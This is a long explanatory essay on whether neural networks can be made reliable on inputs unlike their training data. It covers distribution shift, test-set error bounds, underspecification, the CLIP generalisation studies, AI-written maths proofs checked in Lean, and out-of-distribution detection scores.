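# Can neural networks be made reliable on inputs unlike their training data?

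## What is an unfamiliar input, and what would reliability on one mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, represented as numbers (such as the pixels of a photograph), into an output (such as the label "cat"). In training, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with most of those answers, rather than writing the rule that connects inputs to outputs themselves. Deployment begins when people rely on the outputs for new inputs, whose right answers nobody has supplied. Retraining adjusts the weights again, usually on a larger or corrected set of examples, which produces a different function from the one people were using before.

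The inputs a neural network receives in use often differ from its training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention scans from another hospital's machines, lane markings in another city and speech in another accent. Training determines what a network returns on the training examples but leaves open much of what it returns on inputs far from them. Researchers disagree about how far this can be corrected, and about whether anyone can show in advance that a network will be reliable. Li and colleagues also give a simple example, in which a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels) learns only cats and dogs and then receives a picture of an aeroplane.

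### How an input can be unfamiliar

Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a single source, called the training distribution, that yields each kind of picture, with its label, at some fixed rate. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the source might be the photographs that pet owners upload to one website. Most networks are trained on the assumption that inputs in use will be independent draws from the same source. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Any difference between the inputs in use and the training distribution is a distribution shift. An input unlike the training examples is an unfamiliar input, or technically an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

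Suppose someone shows the classifier a cartoon cat. It has flat colour and thick outlines instead of fur, so it looks unlike anything in the owners' photographs, but the right answer is still "cat". This is covariate shift, which in the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) means that P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Night driving is a more practical example, because a car's camera records the same kinds of object as by day, but they look different.

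Neither label is right for the aeroplane. This is semantic shift, in which inputs belong to categories the network has no label for. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system with no bicycle category encountering a bicycle. The cat-and-dog classifier gives each label a probability, and the two must add up to one, so it cannot answer "neither". Li and colleagues point out that it may put nearly all the probability on one label if the aeroplane shares whatever features separated cats from dogs in training. Adjusting the weights cannot add the missing label. For that reason, as Yang and colleagues explain, researchers mostly use covariate shift to study whether a network still gets the answer right, and semantic shift to study whether a system can recognise that the input is unfamiliar and decline to answer.

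Someone can alter the pixels in a photograph of a dog until the network answers "cat", although any person still sees a dog. The altered photo is an adversarial input, which means somebody chose it to make the network fail. Yang and colleagues classify such inputs as covariate shift, which is formally correct because the right label has not changed, but this hides a difference that matters for reliability. People send cartoons at whatever rate they happen to, and the network may cope with most of them, whereas an attacker sends an altered photo because it makes the network fail. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a 2017 blog post by Goodfellow and Papernot, therefore treats "naturally occurring" inputs and inputs crafted by an attacker as separate problems, and they are worth keeping separate.

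Whether a picture is unfamiliar to a network depends on what the network was trained on, which outsiders often do not know. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, had seemed unusually good at recognising objects in sketches and paintings, and many researchers took this as a sign that it generalised beyond its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested another explanation, that the training data contained plenty of sketches and paintings. The researchers trained CLIP models of one design from scratch on two collections of 57 million images each. One held only natural images, mostly photographs. The other was a random sample of web pictures, an estimated 8 to 14% of which were drawings and other renditions. On test sets of renditions, from which the researchers had removed stray photographs,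 the model trained only on natural images named the right object 17.8% of the time and the other model 39.6%. On natural images they scored 39.7% and 37.0%. The 17.8% score is still well above guessing, so training on natural images did help the model recognise objects in renditions. But much of CLIP's apparent skill on unfamiliar inputs came from training on similar ones.

### Unfamiliar to the network, unforeseen by its developers

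Developers fail to anticipate some scenarios, and these need not be the ones missing from the training data. The automotive standard ISO 21448, usually known as SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), addresses such scenarios. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe or unsafe and whether they are known or unknown. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that "known" refers to what people know beforehand about a scenario's occurrence. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives "samples out of training distribution" as its example of the unknown and unsafe kind, which conflates inputs unlike the training data with scenarios nobody has thought of.

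The cat-and-dog classifier shows that an unforeseen situation is different from an unfamiliar input. Its training photographs may include hundreds of dogs in Halloween costumes, even though no engineer thought about costumes. A dog in a costume is then an unforeseen situation but a familiar input, and the network may handle it well. The engineers may also list photographs taken through a fogged window as a hazard but never collect any, in which case the situation is foreseen but the input is unfamiliar.

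Situations that developers did not foresee and inputs unlike the training data need different remedies. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the SOTIF process, in which identifying a hazard moves it from unknown unsafe to known unsafe, and mitigating it moves it to known safe. Adding "fogged window" to the list of hazards identifies the problem but doesn't change the network's weights. More training data can cover situations that nobody ever identifies. The hard cases that remain are situations that no developer foresaw and no training example resembles. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that unknown scenarios leave a residual risk in any automated driving system, whatever its software. It also describes failures on new data within a system's intended scope, such as a road sign that the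 network does not recognise. Developers can foresee road signs in general without anticipating a particular one.

### What an ordinary test guarantees

For inputs from the training distribution, a simple test gives a guarantee about how often a network will be wrong. The test uses n labelled pictures that played no part in training, and the share the network gets wrong is the observed error. The true error is the probability that it gets the next picture from the same source wrong, which nobody can observe directly. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, compares the test to tossing a biased coin. Each test picture is one toss, the true error is the coin's bias towards "mistake", and the question is how far the share of mistakes in n tosses can be from that bias.

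A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, answers it. The probability that the observed error falls short of the true error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Call that probability δ, solve for ε, and the result is that, with probability at least 1−δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 pictures, a 2% observed error and δ = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 1/δ is about 3.00. Dividing by 2n, or 20,000, gives 0.00015, and the square root of that is about 0.012. Adding this to the observed error gives a bound of about 3.2% on the true error, with 95% confidence. The confidence refers to the draw of the test pictures. If engineers repeated the test many times with fresh sets of 10,000, the bound would fall below the true error in at most one repetition in twenty. The formula is somewhat cautious. Langford recommends computing the coin-toss probabilities exactly,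 which lowers the bound to about 2.25% for these numbers.

The argument doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so the bound holds for any classifier. It does require fresh test pictures. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, warns that calling data a test set does not make it one. If engineers try 100 networks on the same 10,000 pictures and keep the best, they have used the test to choose, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(100/δ). If the chosen network has an observed error of 2%, its ceiling rises to just under 4%. A retrained network also needs a new test, because the old result was for a different function.

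The other requirement is that future pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, each drawn independently. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" in the theory. Suppose the true error is 2% on owners' photographs and 60% on cartoons, and that one day a tenth of the uploads are cartoons. The error in use is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%, or 7.8%, more than twice the ceiling that the test seemed to establish. The test's arithmetic was correct, but the source of the pictures has changed. Since the formula has no term for the new source, the error there could be anything from 0 to 100%, and a larger n does not narrow that range. Seldin makes the general point that when new data come from another distribution, the estimates no longer represent the quantity of interest. He adds that a deployed system can cause this change itself, as when predictions of congestion on a network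 link lead operators to reroute the traffic, which invalidates the predictions.

The bound lapses in a different way for each of the other two pictures. If the classifier must always pick a label, its error on aeroplanes is 100% by definition. An attacker doesn't care about the average error. A classifier that errs on 2% of photographs made around 200 mistakes in that test of 10,000, and an attacker who finds one such photograph can submit it repeatedly. Even without any shift, the bound covers only the average error. If hairless cats make up 1% of the uploads, the network can get every one of them wrong and still have a true error of 2%.

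### Three meanings of "reliable"

Engineers in other fields attach conditions to the word "reliability". In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. People arguing about neural networks often leave out the definition of failure, and at least three definitions are in use.

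In the most common sense, a reliable network is one that is usually right. The test-set bound measures this, and it extends to unfamiliar inputs only when someone can name a source for them. Engineers can gather 10,000 cartoons, test the network on them and get a valid bound for cartoons. They cannot do the same for "everything unlike the training data", because an error rate depends on how often each kind of input turns up, and nobody knows that for unknown inputs.

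A network may instead count as reliable if it abstains when it should. Pan and colleagues score it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. For the aeroplane, this is the only possible success. It requires a score that separates the pictures the network will get wrong from those it will get right. The ability to tell these apart is called discrimination, and it is distinct from calibration. A classifier that gives every picture 98% confidence and is right about 98% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which pictures to hand over.

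In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on a set of open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. The researchers also reworded instructions without changing their meaning, a mild change similar to covariate shift. Many models remained sensitive to the rewording, even though most coped well with deliberately injected technical faults. Two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, are weak evidence for a general trend, but they show that accuracy can rise without the other properties improving as much.

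The strictest meaning is that the network never breaks a stated rule. If the classifier controls a cat flap, for example, the rule might be that the flap must not open for a dog. With a 2% error rate, and errors spread evenly across cats and dogs, it would let in one dog in fifty. That failure rate may be tolerable for a kitchen but would not be for a reactor. A network that answers "dog" to every picture would never break the rule, but it would be very inaccurate because it would misclassify every cat. Rabanser and colleagues leave rule violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would let 99% good behaviour mask a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

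People give four answers to how a network could be made reliable in one or other of these senses. The first is to retrain it by adding its failures to the training examples and fitting the weights again, which Pan and colleagues treat as the counterpart of repairing a machine. The second is to prove mathematically that the network obeys a rule on every input in some defined set. Goodfellow and Papernot argued that security requires this, because an attacker can always send something the testers did not try. The third is to accept that the network will sometimes fail, restrict where it operates and what it can do, and monitor it in service. Pan and colleagues would combine this with retraining. The fourth is to doubt that any of these methods can cover inputs nobody has foreseen, since people can retrain only on failures they have found, prove things only about inputs they have described,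 and set limits only against dangers they at least suspect. Despite their hopes for verification, Goodfellow and Papernot conceded that nobody can imagine all the natural inputs the future will bring, and that perhaps no network will ever be fully robust and accurate.

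## Do more data and larger models settle what a network does on unfamiliar inputs?

Training a larger network on far more examples should leave fewer inputs unfamiliar, and the network may also learn rules that hold beyond its examples. Scale has brought large gains in accuracy, including on inputs that differ from the training data. But many networks can agree on every training example and still disagree on other inputs, and scale does not automatically remove this underlying problem.

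### Many networks fit the same examples

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier measures only whether a picture shows the texture of cat fur (x₁) and whether it shows the outline of a cat (x₂), each 1 for yes and 0 for no. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights, and labels the picture "cat" if the score is above one half. It is trained to score 1 on cats and 0 on dogs. In the owners' photographs, every cat has both features and every dog has neither, so cats score w₁ + w₂ and dogs score 0 whatever the weights are. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit every example perfectly.

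A cartoon cat has the outline but no fur, so its score is w₂. A classifier with the weights (1, 0) labels it a dog, and one with the weights (0, 1) labels it a cat. A million more photographs of the same kind would give the same equation, w₁ + w₂ = 1. A single labelled cartoon cat would add the equation w₂ = 1, leaving (0, 1) as the only possible weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks that do equally well on fresh examples from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled images. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies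 averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so there was almost no reason, on that test, to prefer one over another. When the researchers coarsened the images into large pixels, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies two standard deviations above and below that average would score about 25% and 15%. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict how it would rank on the corrupted ones.

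Copies can also give different answers to individual inputs when their average accuracy is the same. On ObjectNet, a test set of objects in unusual positions, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was only 0.2 points, but two copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% on ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Some of that disagreement follows from low accuracy, because two copies that both get an image wrong can give different wrong answers.

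D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network, BiT, whose developers had first trained it on 300 million images. Its accuracy on low-contrast images averaged 46%, compared with 9% for ResNet-50. The standard deviation between copies rose from 0.8 to 1.9 points, although all the BiT copies shared the same initial training and differed only in the final stage. On pixelated images, the standard deviation fell. So the extra scale made the network much more accurate on corrupted images but didn't reliably make the copies more alike.

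The same thing happened with medical images. The researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the final stage, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two copies whose confidence scores were about equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras differed markedly in calibration on the new one. A hospital buying one of these networks could not have told from the standard test results how well calibrated it would be on the new camera.

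### What theory can promise in a new setting

The test-set bound of the previous section has no term for a change of source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived one that does. It applies to classifiers with two labels. The source error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong in the old setting, and the target error is the share it gets wrong in the new one. Leaving aside a correction for finite samples, the result is

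target error ≤ source error + ½·d + λ

Both d and λ depend on the class of classifiers considered, such as all the functions that a network of a given design can compute with different weights. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on old inputs and how often it disagrees on new ones. It therefore lies between 0 and 2. The term λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both settings.

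The proof compares the trained classifier h with the best joint classifier h*. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the old setting by at most ½·d. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½·d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

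Engineers can measure the source error with an ordinary test and estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it separates them, the larger the divergence. If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%. But λ includes the target error of h*, which engineers can't measure without labels from the new setting.

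A small divergence does not help with this. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an example, shown here with 2,000 points. The points lie along a line and alternate between new and old inputs, starting with a new one. Every old input has the label 0 and every new input has the label 1. The only classifiers available are thresholds, which answer 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. A learner that sees only the old inputs puts the threshold at the far left and makes no mistakes on them. Any two thresholds disagree only on the points between them. Because the points alternate, that stretch holds at most one more input of one kind than of the other, so half the divergence is only 0.001. Yet the learner gets at least 999 of the 1,000 new inputs wrong. Only λ, which is 0.999, reflects this failure.

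This is a case of covariate shift, because one labelling rule covers every point and only the inputs have changed. If the right label for the new inputs had been 0, λ would have been 0 and the classifier perfect. The engineers could not tell the two cases apart, because they would have the same labelled old inputs and the same unlabelled new ones in both. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, without labels from the new setting, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift just because the divergence is small, or just because λ is small. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. This greatly reduces the error in some cases and greatly increases it in others that look the same from the training data.

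More examples from the old setting can lower the source error in the bound but don't change the other two terms. A larger network can compute more functions, so λ, which is a minimum over those functions, can only fall or stay the same, while the divergence, which is a maximum over pairs of them, can only rise or stay the same. A network large enough to separate cartoons from photographs almost perfectly would bring half the divergence close to 1. The bound on the target error would then be about 100%, which is true of any classifier. This doesn't mean the network will fail, but any confidence in it has to come from experiments.

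### The evidence for scale

Experiments show more regularity than the theory requires. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained or collected more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar test sets. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on axes stretched to spread out values near 0 and 100%, the points in many cases fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set built to the original recipe, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). For 162 models that classified satellite images and were tested on images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks in the tests that included both. So did networks trained on anything from 1% to 80% of a training set, with the better-trained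 ones further up.

Where such a line holds, anything that improves accuracy on familiar inputs, including more data, also improves it on unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason to expect scale to help, but it doesn't solve the problem. The models still scored lower in the new setting than in the old one, and more data from the old setting improved their accuracy in the new one only as much as the line predicted. Drawing the line also takes labelled examples from the new setting, the same information that λ requires.

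The finding does not necessarily conflict with the results from the 50 copies of ResNet-50, whose accuracy on familiar inputs predicted so little. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, for which a few points of scatter hardly matter, while D'Amour and colleagues held quality fixed and looked only at the scatter. The two groups also used different shifts, and Miller and colleagues list some artificial corruptions, such as random noise, among the exceptions to their rule.

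CLIP, OpenAI's model from 2021, seemed to improve effective robustness in a way that more data of the same kind could not. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on an unfamiliar test set minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its familiar score. According to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), a model trained on ImageNet that gets 68% of ordinary images right should get roughly 14% of sketches right. CLIP scored 63% on ordinary images and 42% on sketches, so its effective robustness was at least 28 points. Many researchers credited the size and variety of its training data, which consisted of 400 million captioned pictures.

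### Had CLIP already seen the test?

A collection that large might contain the test images or pictures very like them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this in 2023 with a public collection of about 200 million images, to which they added ImageNet. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted everything in the training collection that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million images. The sketches were now no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet, so if near-matches explained CLIP's advantage, a retrained CLIP should have fallen to around 14%. It scored 44.8%, down from 50.2%, so near-matches could not account for a lead of 30 points. They did make some difference, and an unmodified model's accuracy ranged from 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in training to 69% on those with a duplicate.

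The experiment left other drawings in place. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the researchers removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, cars and teapots. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, they estimated that drawings and other renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a collection they had pruned this way, or some 11 million images. This time they removed the whole style, and CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, as the previous section described, challenging their earlier conclusion.

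The researchers also trained pairs of models on collections of between 4 million and 57 million images, which helps show whether more data would have closed the gap. One model in each pair was trained on natural images alone and the other on a mixture. On most sets of renditions, the natural-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as the other, and this ratio hardly changed as the collections grew fourteenfold. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings, but adding drawings was a much more efficient way to improve that accuracy. The largest collection was still small compared with the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP, so the argument that the pattern would continue at that scale relies on how steady the ratio was.

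More varied training data might help where more data of the same kind does not, just as a single cartoon settled the weights of the toy classifier. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this by choosing exactly which styles and objects a CLIP model saw in training. They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on sketches of the same group of objects.

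| What the model saw in training | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of other objects on the answer list | 19.2% |
| Photographs and other styles, plus sketches of other objects on the answer list | 28.1% |
| Photographs and other styles, plus sketches of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
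| Photographs and other styles, plus sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the model had never seen a sketch. The model did generalise to an unfamiliar style, and the gain covers a little over two fifths of the gap to the 44.3% reached by a model trained on sketches of the tested objects. Variety in the training data did not help on Quickdraw, a collection of rough doodles. Kempf and colleagues trace this failure to the network processing doodles largely separately from other pictures, so what it had learned about a photographed cat was of little use for a doodled one. Variety therefore helps when the new style shares enough with the old ones, but engineers cannot easily check whether it does without examples of the new style.

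### When better familiar accuracy misleads

Some of the models in the table did slightly worse after seeing sketches. When the training data also included other styles, adding sketches of some objects lowered accuracy on sketches of the rest from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. If the training sketches show only certain objects, a model can learn that every sketch shows one of those objects, and it will then tend to choose one of them when given a sketch of something else. When the researchers replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. This is consistent with a shortcut, but the shortcut may not explain the entire improvement because the replacements came from a different collection.

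Other shortcuts raise accuracy on familiar inputs but lower it on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have used information that the photograph does not contain, such as how the lesion felt. If so, a network that ignores the ink will score lower on the training hospital's images than one that uses it. But when the network has to make the diagnosis itself, there will be no ink on the skin, and the network that scored higher will do worse. In underspecification, the training data fit both rules equally well, but here they fit the wrong rule better, and more images from the same hospital would strengthen the evidence for it.

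Miller and colleagues found a weaker form of the problem in models that judged whether patches of breast tissue contained tumour. The unfamiliar slides came from a hospital with different staining and imaging methods. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Artificially varying the training images reduced it but didn't eliminate it, and initial training on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable. The straight-line relationship between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy found elsewhere can therefore be absent in a real medical application, and researchers discovered this only by testing on labelled slides from the new hospital. The results do not show that higher familiar accuracy causes lower unfamiliar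 accuracy.

### Language models and new mathematics

The CLIP experiments are harder to run on language models, because their training text covers so much that few people can say what it lacks. Underspecification does still occur in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and then trained each one further 20 times on particular tasks. When working out whom a pronoun refers to, the models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they varied considerably in how far they relied on stereotypes about which professions women hold. Much more capable models are still sensitive to reworded instructions, a related weakness that Rabanser and colleagues found.

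Recent results in mathematics are the best evidence on the other side. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI provided that number with a much larger release on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, all by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover roughly one in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result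 used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven specialists in computer-checked proof, write that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems".

Nobody had solved the problem, so the training data cannot have contained a solution to copy. The manuscripts therefore rule out the view that networks only retrieve what they have seen, or something close to it. For CLIP, researchers had to delete millions of images to create a similar safeguard against copying.

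It is less clear how far beyond their training data models can go, and the second CLIP experiment suggests why. Removing near-copies of the test sketches left millions of other drawings in the training data. Similarly, a model that proves a new theorem in algebra has presumably been trained on a great deal of algebra, including definitions, standard techniques and proofs of related results, so the kind of input is familiar even though the theorem is new. A test comparable to removing all drawings would be to train a model on text without any algebra and then ask it for algebraic proofs. Combining familiar techniques in a way no mathematician had managed is a great achievement, and may be most of what research consists of, but it doesn't show how a network will handle a hospital scanner whose images resemble nothing in its training data. Exceptionally skilled systems can also fail in strange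 ways, as superhuman Go programs do when they lose to certain odd strategies.

Solving one problem in eleven is also different from being reliable, in the sense of usually being right. Failing on the other ten is no fault in the model, since human experts had failed on them too. But the release shows what the model can do at its best, while reliability is about what it does on the next input, including whether it recognises a wrong answer.

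### What it means that a proof can be checked

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The model had presented a wrong proof as correct, just as a classifier can give an aeroplane the wrong label with high confidence. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof line by line, but the three withdrawn ones did not. The checker would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign.

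A Lean proof is correct or incorrect regardless of how anyone found it. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the program relies on a small trusted core, and that users can export a proof and check it with independent software. The independent check matters because the core can have faults, such as a 2026 soundness bug that could let a false proof through. Independent checkers are unlikely to share exactly the same bug. None of this requires trusting the neural network. A network that proposes a hundred wrong proofs and one right one is still useful, because the checker discards the wrong ones.

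The checker establishes that the code proves the statement written in it, but people still have to make sure that this is the statement they care about. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns sums of powers of positive whole numbers. A natural way to write it in Lean is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempt to prove the statement, but it accepts it as well formed. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture.

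Reading a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics, and its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading those definitions is still much less work than following the proof, and once someone has confirmed them, a computer can check the rest.

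The checker matters more for reliability than the size of the model. A system that publishes only proofs that pass the check is reliable in that it abstains when it should, even if its network is usually wrong. Few of the tasks discussed so far allow such a check. When a classifier labels a cartoon "cat", a program could confirm the label only by recognising cats in cartoons, which is the ability in doubt. A doctor can check a tumour label by examining the tissue, but that takes the labour the network was supposed to save. Mathematicians also lose little when a network fails. OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems and set aside the thousands that produced no result, losing only computing time, whereas a network that steers a car has to act before anyone can check its answer.

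## Can a network tell that an input is unfamiliar?

When nobody can check a network's answer in time, a warning that the answer may be wrong lets the system stop or call a person instead of acting on a guess. Researchers mostly try to produce this warning with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which scores how familiar each input looks and flags those that score too low. These scores reliably catch some kinds of unfamiliar input but do no better than chance on others.

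### From a score to a flag

Most detectors reuse numbers that a classifier computes anyway. Just before its output, a classifier produces one raw number per label, known as a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the total. The simplest familiarity score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If fₖ(x) is the logit of label k for the input x, then

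MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Suppose a network sorts pictures into aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its logits for one picture are 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 407.1, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 403.4/407.1, or 0.99. For a more doubtful picture, the logits might be 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.72 and 2.23, so the MSP is 3.32/8.26, or 0.40, not far above the minimum of one third. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would classify the first picture and flag the second.

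The energy score skips the division:

E(x) = −ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

An input with low energy counts as familiar. The two pictures have energies of −6.0 and −2.1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 1, −4 and −5 would also give an MSP of 0.99. But their energy is −1.0, so the input would look much less familiar. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that the energy score often separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than MSP does.

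Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers in the layer before the logits. Call the features of an input e(x), their average over the training examples of label c μ_c, and their covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis score is

M(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

This is the squared distance to the nearest label's average, with a minus sign so that a higher score means a more familiar input. The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales the distance by how much each feature normally varies. If the features vary independently, a gap of 2 in a feature with a variance of 4 adds 4/4 = 1 to the squared distance, while the same gap in a feature with a variance of 0.25 adds 16.

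Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. If three familiar pictures score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.95 and 0.40, the familiar picture scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

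AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a system in use has only one. Researchers therefore often also report the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that go unflagged when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Engineers can set that threshold using only familiar inputs, and a method called conformal prediction can attach a statistical guarantee to it. To measure the miss rate, they also need unfamiliar inputs to test.

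Neither figure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are unfamiliar and the miss rate is 50%. The detector flags 50 unfamiliar uploads and 495 familiar ones, so only about one flag in eleven is correct.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not fix these detectors' failures. MSP and energy measure whether the network is uncertain which label to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input's features are unlike those of the training examples. Neither property is the same as whether the input came from the training distribution, and the researchers built cases in which the difference matters.

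In one experiment, a network trained to 95% accuracy on small pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. A network can use fur, legs and a face to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, and dogs have all of these. Training didn't reward the network for computing a feature that separates cats from dogs.

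Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the formulas by giving a detector information that no real detector has. Using four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar images, they trained a simple classifier, the oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder collections from familiar images when tested on images held back from its training. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. This claim is slightly too strong, because the oracle could draw only a straight boundary and a curved one might do better. However, a detector that has never seen the unfamiliar images is unlikely to find that curved boundary.

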